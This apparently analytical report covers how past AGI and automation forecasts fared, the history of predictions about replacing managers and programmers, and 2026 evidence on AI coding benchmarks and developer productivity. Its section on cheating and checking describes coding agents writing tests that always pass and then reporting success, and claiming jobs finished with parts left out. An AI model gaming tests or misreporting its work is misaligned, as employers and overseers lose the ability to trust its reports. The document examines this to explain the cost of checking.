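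These forecasters overestimated progress in carbon removal, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.6 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The group median was much more accurate than a typical individual, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either. The rule did well partly because some questions were about quantities that change slowly. Still, its accuracy is a reason to take the trend-based forecasts seriously for the next year or two.

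### Dated statements by industry leaders

Company leaders give shorter deadlines, so more of their statements are due for scoring. The outcomes below are as of early December 2026.

| Who | When | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
| Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta | January 2025 | AI that can be "a sort of midlevel engineer" | End of 2025 | Too vague to score |
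| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Probably false |
| Elon Musk | 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything" | End of 2026 | Looks false |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | 2025 | AI better, faster and cheaper at any job done on a screen | End of 2026 | Looks false |
| Sam Altman | October 2025 | An AI research assistant at the level of an intern | September 2026 | Arguably met |
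| OpenAI | 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | True, and too cautious |

Amodei didn't say whose code his prediction covered or how to measure it. jessicata, who reviews AI predictions every year on LessWrong, marked it false and linked to an analysis that found it untrue even at Anthropic. A reader objected that Amodei might have meant lines of code, and that the share could have been quite high by that measure. The choice of measure matters a great deal for jobs. If an agent writes 900 of the 1,000 lines for the online shop's split payments, it has written 90% of the code, but a developer may still have done most of the thinking. Amodei was probably wrong by months rather than years, since some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote code themselves by January 2026.

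Zuckerberg's prediction can't be scored because it is unclear whether he meant an AI that could do many of a mid-level engineer's tasks or one that could take over the job. He said that Meta and other companies would "probably" have an AI in 2025 that would "effectively" be a sort of mid-level engineer. By the end of that year, coding agents could do many of those tasks, but they could not take over such an engineer's job for six months.

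Altman described the research intern as an internal goal and warned that OpenAI might miss it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the month of the deadline, and had reportedly shown the model doing a week of a junior AI researcher's work. That seems close enough to count as meeting the goal, but OpenAI chose the test. Human interns also improve over the summer, and nobody has said whether the goal included such improvement.

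Musk has moved his predicted date back by about a year each year. In 2024 he expected AI smarter than any person in 2025. In 2025 he said superintelligence would come that year or, failing that, "next year for sure". By January 2026 his range extended to the end of 2027. These forecasts changed too often to be useful for planning, even if a later one proves right.

Mostaque's prediction is the closest to the claim about office jobs. Epoch AI's test in November 2026 counts strongly against it, since neither of the leading models met Epoch's standard for employees when doing Epoch's own work. Replacing people has proved even harder. In 2025 an anonymous commentator predicted that Manus, a Chinese agent, would take over half of all white-collar jobs after six months of improvement, and jessicata easily judged this false.

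OpenAI underestimated how soon AI would make significant discoveries. It expected very small ones in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones from 2028. But one of its models solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Even people with good reason to be optimistic and early access to the models can underestimate a specific ability.

jessicata scored predictions about 2025 and found most of them too optimistic, but warns that people who expect a dramatic year are more likely to say so. The sceptic Gary Marcus correctly forecast that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four tasks on a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The journalist Kevin Roose avoided having to define AGI by predicting only that a company would *claim* to have built it, probably in 2026 or 2027. Greg Brockman made that claim in September 2026.

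Forecasts that extended a measured trend did fairly well. In 2025 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser expected models to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon passed eight hours in early March. Ryan Greenblatt expected horizons to double every 170 days and to reach two weeks around the start of 2028. They had reached about one working week by November 2026, and at METR's latest growth rate they would reach two weeks by about March 2027, roughly ten months earlier than he forecast.

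### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it describes events month by month. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that 2027 was close to the year each author considered most likely for AGI. Readers often took it as the authors' median date instead. Lifland says it had been Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in 2024, but his median had moved later by the time they published. They kept the original dates because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

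In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and concluded that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. In the scenario, AI automates coding in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 75% of the predicted pace, this would take 28 months, until summer 2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months, until early 2028.

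Some of the story's details were more accurate than others. The authors thought "Coding Automation", the title of the section on early 2026, had held up very well. The section on mid-2026 described China merging its AI projects into a national effort, which didn't happen. China's best models were about four months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with about six in the story. The largest error was in predicting public attention to AI, although the authors suspected they had picked a poor survey to measure it.

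In August, how much AI was speeding up AI research was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. Three months later, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the same group found that this acceleration was ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be right, because the August grade mostly measured how far AI had come since April 2025, while the November finding concerned how fast it was advancing at that point.

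In the scenario, AI made software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. In November the group estimated that AI was making overall progress, including growth in computing power, 1.7 times as fast. If software accounts for half to two thirds of progress, as Cotra assumes, software progress alone would have to be 2 to 2.4 times as fast. But METR was mostly measuring an acceleration that had begun by the time of the August grade, so the new verdict came largely from better information.

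The accuracy of *AI 2027* so far is also weak evidence for its most dramatic prediction, that AI will take over its own research and improve enormously within a year. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who doubts that AI will transform the economy as quickly as the scenario describes, predicted in 2025 that it would look about right until around 2029. Until the end of 2026, the scenario mostly contains better coding agents and more investment, which many people expected. It differs from other forecasts in what happens after that.

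### Why AGI dates were early and other dates late

Part of the pattern arises because AGI forecasts can so far only be proved too early. A forecast of AGI by 1985 failed when that year passed, but a forecast of AGI in 2100 can't be proved too late until AGI arrives. Forecasts of olympiad medals and test scores can already be proved too early or too late. Many of the late AGI dates from past surveys may also be wrong, but this won't be known for years.

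Who is forecasting also matters. Simon, Musk and the people on jessicata's list volunteered their predictions, and people who expect something dramatic are more likely to speak up. Michie's computer scientists, Grace's researchers and the XPT participants were asked for theirs. In both the 1970s and the 2020s, the people polled gave later dates than the famous optimists did. Their caution looked wise in the first period because progress was slow, but it looked complacent in the second because progress was fast.

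Forecasters often give about the same number of years, however fast AI is progressing. "Twenty years" was too short in 1965, when computers were billions of times too weak to train anything like a modern language model. A researcher who said "27 years" in 2023 about a famous mathematical problem made the same sort of guess in a decade of much faster progress. People who forecast AGI may never find out whether they were right, and Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts become good at forecasting when they find out quickly.

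It is also easier for AI to do well on tests than in jobs. Once a test becomes popular, companies train their models to do well on it, and sometimes its questions leak into the training data. Sarma and colleagues report that the top score on MMLU rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023. They also cite research in which GPT-4 could guess missing answer options on that exam 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen some of the questions. Leaked questions can't be the whole explanation for AI's progress, because the olympiad sets new problems every year and there was no existing solution to Navier-Stokes to leak. But the difference between tests and jobs is one reason why someone could predict test scores correctly and still predict AGI too early. Simon made a similar mistake when he saw programs prove theorems and play chess, which are hard for people, and assumed that everything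 else would follow.

### How far the record can guide a forecast

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main ways of forecasting AGI, including surveys, prediction markets, trends and models based on computing power. Their main objection to all of them is that AGI hasn't clearly arrived, so nobody can check whether forecasters who give it a 30% chance by some date are right 30% of the time. A forecaster may be excellent at predicting next year's test scores and poor at predicting AGI, and there is no agreed way to weigh an AI researcher's technical knowledge against a superforecaster's skill. The XPT results don't help, because participants who did well on the short-term questions had no consistent view of the long-term risks.

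The RAND review rates several kinds of evidence for robustness, meaning how consistent and independent the evidence is. It gives a "high" rating to trends in computing power and investment, and to the general movement of AGI forecasts towards earlier dates. Forecasts of specific dates and of economic effects get a "low" rating.

The Metaculus median date for AGI moved about 37 years earlier between 2020 and early 2026, from about 2070 to about 2033. Forecasters who expect to move their date earlier next year should move it now, so the past trend is a poor reason to subtract more years from a current forecast. The trend also doesn't always continue, as 80,000 Hours found that the median date rose by two years in the 12 months to February 2026.

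Past predictions mostly give forecasters a reason to be less confident. Simon's failed prediction is a reason for people who give AGI a 95% chance by the end of 2036 to lower their estimate. People who give it 5% should raise theirs, because superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning the olympiad medal it later won. The invented forecaster who gives AGI a 56% chance by then has less to correct, because spreading the dates more widely would move some probability earlier and some later.

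The leaders of AI companies could be right about the decade even though leaders have often been wrong about the year. 80,000 Hours considers them historically too optimistic, but also among the most accurate about recent progress. Simon predicted twenty years, and 61 have passed so far, about three times as many. If AGI also took three times as long as Hassabis's estimate of two to three years, it would arrive between late 2032 and late 2035, still within the ten-year claim. But Simon's error is still growing, and Hassabis's could exceed a factor of three.

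In 2030 the XPT's organisers will settle one of its AGI questions by checking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

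## Earlier predictions that computers would replace programmers and managers

People have predicted that computers would take over management for nearly as long as businesses have used them. In 1955, *Automatic Management*, an article in the journal Management Science, predicted that scientific research would make management "increasingly automatic". People made similar predictions about programming whenever a new kind of programming tool came out. By the end of the century, there were far more managers and programmers than when these forecasts began.

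### What Leavitt, Whisler and Simon expected

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler made the best-known forecast about middle managers in "Management in the 1980's", which the Harvard Business Review published in 1958. They used a new phrase, "information technology", for fast computers, mathematical decision-making methods, and programs that might one day imitate thinking. They were writing about large industrial firms, as Technology Decisions' *Management in the 2040s* recounts. They expected specialists, most of whose jobs didn't exist yet, to take over planning, and top managers to take back much of the creative work they had delegated. A few middle managers would join top management, but many others' jobs would become more routine and less well paid.

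Their reasoning began with what middle managers did. The head of a 1950s company could not read reports from fifty warehouses, so layers of managers summarised what was happening below them and turned instructions from above into orders. A computer could add up the stock in all fifty warehouses overnight, and a formula could decide what to reorder. The warehouse manager would then carry out decisions instead of making them, much as factory workers did after engineers with stopwatches had redesigned their jobs.

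Herbert Simon, whose general forecast for AI failed in 1985, wrote an essay in 1960 on whether machines would manage the corporation. He predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically capable of "any and all human functions in organizations". He still expected companies to employ executives, because of what economists call comparative advantage. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes at length from the essay.

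In Simon's example, a computer makes investment decisions a hundred times as fast as an executive but handles employees' grievances only ten times as fast. An hour of computer time therefore saves a hundred executive hours on investments but only ten on grievances, so the company should give the computer the investments and the executive the grievances, even though the computer is faster at both. Simon expected less need for managers as supervisors, but he also expected people to move from assembly work and routine maintenance into design, management and personal service. "Perhaps more of us will be salesmen," he added. A year earlier, the RAND paper *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) similarly predicted that, as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between person and computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economics.

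### What happened to the managers

By 1966 Leavitt reported little change. Computers had taken over payrolls and were starting to schedule production, but *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, by Klahr and Leavitt, said that middle line managers "have not been swept away". Information was moving to the centre of companies, but decisions mostly stayed where they were. Klahr and Leavitt pointed out that the forecast was for the 1980s, so it still had time to come true.

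The management writer Peter Drucker was harsher. In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization* he recalls experts who had expected middle management to disappear by 1980, a stronger claim than Leavitt and Whisler had made. "Very few predictions have been disproven so fast and so completely," he wrote, because a boom in middle management began just as the predictions became popular and lasted twenty years. The growth continued afterwards. The US government's household survey counted about 10.8 million executives, administrators and managers in 1983 and 19.8 million in 2000, a rise from 11% to 15% of employed people. This category also includes chief executives and accountants, so the figures don't show exactly how middle managers fared.

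Companies did remove some layers of management. *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2003) studied more than 300 large American companies between 1986 and 1998. The average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from 4.5 to 6.8. In the 51 companies with data for every year, it rose from 4.4 to 8.2, while the average number of positions between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell from 1.58 to 1.18. Growth can't explain this, since the average size of those 51 companies fell from 86,000 employees to 74,000. Some companies had abolished the post of chief operating officer, which usually came between the chief executive and everyone else.

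This change came later than Leavitt and Whisler forecast and fits their prediction only in part. They expected power to move upwards, but Rajan and Wulf found that division heads gained authority and earned more as they moved closer to the top. Rajan and Wulf's data also cover the upper end of the hierarchy, far above the manager of eight developers. They list information technology as one of three possible causes, alongside tougher competition and pressure from shareholders, but don't test which mattered most.

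*Middle Management Downsizing*, a survey of 155 American city governments, suggests why researchers kept getting contradictory results. Computers were associated with fewer middle managers in some cities and more in others, depending on who controlled decisions about computing. Senior managers could use the technology to cut the ranks below them, while middle managers could use it to justify more staff.

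### Why better tools did not remove the hierarchy

The economist Luis Garicano offered an explanation of what middle managers are for in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, workers learn to solve the problems they meet often and pass the rare ones up to a manager who has learned more. A firm could teach everyone everything, but most of that training would go to waste. A hierarchy lets many people draw on the knowledge of a few. In simplified form, the number of workers one manager can support is:

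workers per manager = manager's hours ÷ (problems each worker passes up × hours needed to answer one)

If each worker meets 20 problems a week, solves 18 and passes two up to a manager, who spends an hour on each, a manager with a 40-hour week can support 20 workers. If a good database lets the workers solve 19 problems themselves, the manager can support 40, and the workers make more of the decisions. If the firm gets email instead, each answer takes only half an hour. Because asking for help takes less time, the firm may hire less experienced workers, who solve 16 problems and pass up four. The manager still supports 20 people but makes twice as many of the decisions.

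Bloom, Garicano and colleagues later tested this with data from manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization* found that tools for getting information were associated with more autonomy and wider spans of control. For plant managers the tool was software that tracks a whole company's orders and stock, and for production workers it was computer-aided design and manufacturing. Data networks, which make it easier to ask the boss, were associated with less autonomy for both groups. The results held up when the economists used differences in telephone costs caused by national regulation to address the possibility that firms that already trust their staff buy different software.

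On this account, Leavitt and Whisler were wrong to assume that all information technology moves decisions up the hierarchy. Communication tools do that, but information tools move decisions down, and companies bought both. The question isn't entirely settled, because a more recent theoretical study described in Fair Observer (2024) disputes the common view that technology gives lower-level managers more power, though the study relies on a model rather than data from firms.

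Leavitt, who had co-written the most famous forecast about middle managers, had meanwhile considered how computers would affect beginners. In *The Manager Of Tomorrow* (1963), he expected managers to make bigger decisions and to need more analysis and less instinct. He therefore expected them to need more training, but thought firms would hire "finished eggheads" from graduate schools instead of paying to train their own.

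### Programming without programmers

Early programmers wrote instructions one small operation at a time, in a form close to the machine's own. IBM's Fortran, released in 1957, let them write something like ordinary algebra, which a program called a compiler translated into machine instructions. Fortran's designers had predicted in 1954 that it would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". A few years later, Cobol used English words for business programs, partly in the hope that managers could read them.

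These high-level languages did much of what their designers hoped. Programmers wrote about as many lines a day as before, but each line did more. The consultant Roger Clarke recalls that productivity in the 1970s was much higher than with the older languages, and that programmers needed less skill. If the amount of software had stayed the same, most programmers would have lost their jobs. Instead, companies computerised reservations, bank accounts and factory schedules that they couldn't have afforded to program before.

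In *Application development without programmers*, Martin (1982) promoted what people came to call fourth-generation languages, in which the user describes the result and the computer works out the steps. "Show last month's sales by region" might take one or two lines instead of a page of Cobol. In the preface, which the developer Simon Willison quotes, Martin promised a major change for many people in data processing, "from the DP manager to the junior programmer", and expected many of them to resist it.

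INPUT's *Fourth Generation Languages Update*, a market-research report from the 1980s, was subtitled "Potential Unrealized" and called the claims for these languages "all too familiar" to anyone who knew the history of programming languages. This was a little unfair, since fourth-generation languages became standard for querying databases and producing reports, and spreadsheets let accountants build calculations they would once have requested from a programmer. Martin was right that much of this work no longer needed programmers, but if he thought they would have nothing else to do, he was wrong.

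The number of American programmers has fallen since the early 1980s, but total employment in programming, systems analysis and software development has roughly tripled. In 1983, the year after Martin's book, the US household survey counted about 443,000 computer programmers and 276,000 systems analysts, who worked out what a system should do. By 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 120,000 programmers, 1.7 million software developers and half a million systems analysts. The two counts use different methods and many people changed titles, so the trend is more reliable than the exact numbers.

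The bureau uses "programmer" mainly for people who turn someone else's design into working code. Employment under that title fell by nearly three quarters, while jobs that combine design with coding multiplied. The old forecast was therefore roughly right about this narrow job but badly wrong about the wider profession.

### Brooks and the part that tools left alone

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave the standard explanation in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. He called some of the difficulty of software essential, meaning that it comes from the problem itself. Somebody has to work out what the program should do in every case and how all the parts fit together. He called the rest accidental, meaning that it comes from the tools. Expressing a discount in machine instructions, for example, is an accidental difficulty, and high-level languages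 had already removed most of that kind of work.

Brooks concluded that no single new tool was likely to make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. Even a tool that removed all the accidental work, meaning work that isn't inherent in building software, could do so only if that work took up more than nine tenths of their time.

Martin's tools needed a precise request, and producing one was most of the difficulty. In the online shop example, a programmer might write the rule for charging two cards in a few lines of a fourth-generation language. Someone would still have to decide whether a failure on the second card cancels the charge on the first, how long the shop holds the goods, and which card gets the refund if the customer returns half the order. An accountant who worked through all these cases would be doing much of a developer's job.

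### Whether the precedent still applies

This history is good evidence about partial automation but very weak evidence about complete automation. The old tools automated part of a job, and developers and managers moved on to harder work. That may not happen again with AGI, which could do the whole job. Simon did predict machines that could do everything in an organisation, but he was wrong about the machines, so nobody found out what companies would have done with them.

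Brooks's distinction doesn't rule out AGI replacing developers either. Essential work is hard for anyone who does it, but he never showed that only people can do it. Coding agents already accept vague requests, ask questions such as what should happen if the second card fails, and suggest answers. A system that did this reliably would be doing essential work, which Fortran and Martin's tools did not do. The shop would still have to choose an answer, but that takes much less time than discovering the question.

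Comparative advantage is also less reassuring than it was in 1960, when an hour on a large computer cost hundreds of dollars and companies had to ration it. In Simon's example, an hour of computer time replaces ten hours of an executive's work on grievances. If that hour costs $500, an executive who earns less than $50 an hour is cheaper. If it costs $20, the executive has to work for less than $2 an hour to be cheaper. Comparative advantage could still leave people with useful work, but that work might not pay enough to live on.

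Garicano's model also gives a different result for AGI. If workers, human or artificial, each faced 20 problems a week and solved 99.9% of them, each would refer one problem a year to a manager, and a single manager could support 2,000 workers. The formula that explains why managers kept their jobs after databases arrived therefore implies that almost none would keep them after AGI. But the model probably exaggerates the losses, because its managers only answer questions and do not hire, settle disputes or take the blame.

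Langlois expected machines to stay specialised because it was usually cheaper to simplify a task for a narrow machine than to build a flexible one, just as railway companies laid tracks instead of inventing a locomotive that could climb over rocks. He expected people to keep the jobs that required flexibility. Large language models have weakened this argument, because a company can train one general model and spread the cost over millions of different tasks.

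He also gives the example of automatic telephone exchanges, which took over the whole job of the operators who connected calls by hand. The exchanges created jobs for technicians, and later for programmers, because they could not maintain or program themselves. A coding agent that still needs a developer to check its work creates jobs in the same way, but an AGI that could check and repair its own work would need far fewer people.

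## How much software work AI can do

In late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but a developer still has to check it. The best agent succeeds only about half the time at making difficult changes to established software that the software's owners would accept. Nobody has directly measured what share of a developer's whole job AI now does. The evidence comes from tests of single tasks, experiments on developers' speed and surveys of developers' opinions, and the results differ widely.

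### From working code to acceptable code

Until early 2026 the industry's usual test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from twelve public Python projects. The agent got a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. One set of tests then checked whether the agent had fixed the bug, and another checked whether it had broken anything else. The best score had reached 80.9% when OpenAI, which created the benchmark, stopped reporting results on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives OpenAI's reasons.

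One reason was that many of the tests were flawed. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to faults the agent hadn't been told about. That makes about 82 bad problems, or 16% of the full set, so a model would have struggled to score much above 84% without cheating.

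The other reason was that some of the answers were in the models' training data. The twelve projects are public, and AI companies train on public code. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced one of the original fixes exactly. By 2026 a higher score could just mean that a model had memorized more of the answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test "flawed".

Even with perfect tests, it would have measured too little, because a senior developer may send back a working change that duplicates existing code or alters six files where two would do. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode to measure whether changes also meet this standard. More than twenty developers wrote tasks based on open-source projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The instructions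 are deliberately short, so the agent has to work out the rest from the code, as a new contributor would.

For each task, the maintainer lists the conditions a change must meet. Some are blockers, meaning the maintainer would reject any change that fails one. A change that fails a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it earns points for qualities such as readability. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there would not have caught the fault.

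In one task the agent had to send every warning message through a new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the other lines directly to the error output. The program still behaves correctly, but if someone later changes the function to write warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. The maintainer had classed this flaw as a blocker, so Opus 4.8 scored zero.

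Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version of the benchmark from October, in which the reference solutions change 67% more files. This version puts more weight on thoroughness, such as noticing that nearby code also has the fault described in the request. Claude Opus 5.5 led at first with 45.5%. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% two weeks later, against 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

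It is tempting to read 49.1% as the share of changes that a maintainer would accept, but the score combines two things:

score = share of changes that pass every blocker × average points of those changes

At least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's changes passed, since no change can earn more than 100% of the points. If the passing changes earned 90% of the points on average, about 55% passed. At a slightly lower effort setting, the average cost per task was $6.72, about what a developer paid $50 an hour earns in eight minutes.

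Results depend heavily on the kind of code. Kryukov and Petrov's *Agents on Rails* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1, the previous version, succeeded in 92% of its attempts at 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites. It solved 73.7% of the Kotlin project's benchmark for its own programming language. But it scored only 38.8% in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), which uses private code licensed from companies, and that was the best result. The private tasks include billing, tax calculations and moving customers between systems, and no model could have seen the answers in training. The exact figure is uncertain because there are only ten tasks, but this test is probably the closest of the three to most developers' paid work.

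### Whole projects for paying clients

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI agent can complete entire freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it includes 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000. The average project therefore took about 25 hours and cost nearly $600. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

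The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1%.

Part of the rise came from a better set-up. The testers added a second agent that criticises the first one's work until the second agent approves it, and they raised the spending limit for Fable 5 to $150 a project. That is still about a quarter of the average professional fee.

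Many of the index's projects are 3D models, floor plans or animations, so it measures software work less directly than its name suggests. An agent could be excellent at building web applications and still score below 50%. The Center for AI Safety lists coding among the jobs that take people a long time but that models now finish in minutes, whereas models fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a professional. Across the index, agents do no worse on projects that take people longer, so METR's time horizons don't apply to this work. The projects are also self-contained, so a freelancer who builds a small web application doesn't have to fit it into old code written by other people or maintain it afterwards.

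### Developers who thought they were faster

An agent's success rate doesn't measure how much time it saves, since someone has to write the request, wait, read the result and often correct it. METR measured the effect of AI on working time in the first half of 2025. Experienced developers listed jobs they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each job whether they could use AI. The jobs took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. According to the blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), the developers believed AI had made them faster.

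People often draw too much from this well-known result. METR (2025) worried that readers would conclude AI tools were useless, even though its other research showed AI completing tasks that take people one to two hours. The developers already knew their projects well, which left less for AI to add, and they used tools from early 2025.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second study, which began that August and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study and 4% less for the 47 newcomers. The coding uplift, calculated as 1 ÷ (1 − share of time saved), is 1.22 for the returning developers and 1.04 for the newcomers. The confidence intervals for both groups include no effect.

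The true figures were almost certainly higher. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some jobs from the study because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has one of these 20-hour jobs and nine others that take five hours each with or without AI. Doing all ten takes 65 hours by hand and 47 with AI, an uplift of 1.38. If the developer submits only the nine, the measured uplift is 1.

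Other developers refused to take part, and METR had made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One participant finished none of the jobs assigned to be done without AI. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so it was unclear how long a job had taken. METR concluded that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

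### Why the companies' figures are higher

AI companies report much larger gains. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes a survey of 132 engineers at Anthropic in late 2025, who put their productivity gain at 50%. By April 2026 the average answer in Anthropic's internal survey was an uplift of 4. An uplift can be converted into the share of working hours that AI saves, which is the nearest thing available to a share of the job:

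| Evidence | When | Uplift | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | Early 2025 | 0.84 | None (19% more time) |
| METR's second study, new developers | From August 2025 | 1.04 | 4% |
| METR's second study, returning developers | From August 2025 | 1.22 | 18% |
| Anthropic's staff | Late 2025 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Anthropic's staff | April 2026 | 4 | 75% |

Some of the difference is real. The models improved quickly, and in METR's pilot experiment of November 2026, people worked about 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with a model from the start of the year. Anthropic's engineers also know the tools unusually well. Much of their code is only a few years old, and they can rearrange their work around agents in ways a bank with a forty-year-old payment system can't.

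Self-reports probably account for much of the rest. The first trial showed that developers can get even the direction of the effect wrong. They also find it hard to value work they wouldn't otherwise have done. If an agent spends an hour building a chart that would have taken forty hours by hand, the engineer may count that as a fortyfold gain. But if nobody would have spent more than two hours on that chart, the agent saved the company one or two hours.

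The share of code that AI writes is even more misleading. Suppose a developer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest on reading, meetings, testing and reviews. If AI wrote all of the code instantly, the developer would do the same work in 70% of the time, an uplift of 1.43. So a company can truthfully announce that AI writes nearly all of its code while its developers are less than one and a half times as fast. The share also varies widely between workplaces. In February 2026, when some of Anthropic's engineers had already stopped writing code themselves, METR noted that the company's agent, Claude Code, wrote about 4% of the changes that developers recorded on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

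An uplift of about 2 is a reasonable guess for AI companies in late 2026, which would mean that AI saves about half of a developer's hours. Kokotajlo chose the same figure in August. The uplift is probably lower at most other firms, but nobody has good measurements from them for the second half of the year.

### Cheating, omissions and the cost of checking

The time a developer saves depends on how closely the agent's work needs checking. If an agent's attempt succeeds with probability p, checking it takes c hours and doing the job by hand takes h hours, then:

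expected hours = c + (1 − p) × h

This assumes that the developer always recognises failed attempts and throws them away. For a job that takes eight hours by hand and two to check, an agent that succeeds half the time cuts the expected time to six hours, an uplift of 1.33. The uplift is 2.9 at a 90% success rate and 4 with a perfect agent. It can't go higher unless the developer spends less time checking. The uplift of 20 that Kokotajlo associates with an Automated Coder would require a check of no more than 24 minutes.

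Developers can safely check an agent's work less if its failures are easy to see, but agents sometimes hide them. An agent asked to fix the software that applies the online shop's discounts might write a test that passes no matter what the software does, then report that all tests pass.

If an agent cheated on 4% of its jobs, a team that gave it fifty jobs a day would receive about two dishonest results daily, without knowing which two. At 1%, the team would receive about one every two days. That difference could matter more than a few points on FrontierCode to an employer deciding how much of the agent's work to check.

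An agent can also leave something out without faking anything. Suppose it is moving the shop's customers to a new billing system and the file of pending refunds is missing. If it moves everything else and reports that it has finished, the shop may not learn about the missing refunds until customers complain. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work and rarely look at it critically, so an agent's report that it has finished a job is weak evidence that it has.

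Having a second AI check the work has helped only partly so far. One project in the Remote Labor Index called for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator and submitted it with a crude, malformed 3D model, a flaw that a checker would notice only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to do this kind of checking, and tuned it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then estimated that GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 17.9% of projects, while human evaluators had accepted only 6.25%. It did rank the models in nearly the right order, so an AI checker may be able to choose the better of two attempts even if it can't reliably judge whether either is acceptable.

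### The work that remains

Cognition says, based on its experience with Devin, that agents struggle to infer what the user wants, respect unstated constraints, and foresee the long-term consequences of a change. For example, someone still has to decide whether split payments at the online shop should work for gift cards. If the agent doesn't ask, it may build something that works but isn't what the shop wants.

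Large old systems are difficult for a similar reason. For example, a rule that one client's invoices must go out on a Thursday may exist only in an odd line of code and in somebody's memory. The low score on companies' private code suggests that agents often miss such rules. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 helped the company's engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, so work on old code is no longer safe from automation.

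The remaining work is reviewing changes and answering for failures. If a faulty tax calculation overcharges three thousand customers, an agent may find the cause faster than any employee, but a person still has to decide whether to suspend sales, and the directors will want to know who approved the change. Agents are starting to take over some of the coordination too. Franzen quotes an engineer at the software company Datadog who compared Fable 5.2 to an incident commander because it used faster models to gather information while it directed the work. The testimonial shows that this is possible, but Anthropic selected it for the model's launch, so it may not be typical.

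### Whether the rest is close

The best argument that full automation is near is the speed of improvement. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success rose about sevenfold between October 2025 and July 2026, doubling roughly every three months. At that pace, the best agent would reach a 90% success rate around the end of 2027 and 99% in late 2028. But Mertens and colleagues' tests of ordinary office tasks, which ended in 2025, implied a doubling time of about two years.

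FrontierCode also weakens a common reason for expecting progress to stall, which is the assumption that a computer can check whether code works but not whether a senior developer would like it. Lu and colleagues turned much of that judgement into conditions a program can mark, with a language model grading matters of style. Companies can train models on whatever they can mark. Preparing 150 tasks at 40 hours each takes 6,000 hours of very good developers' time, but the leading AI companies can easily afford that.

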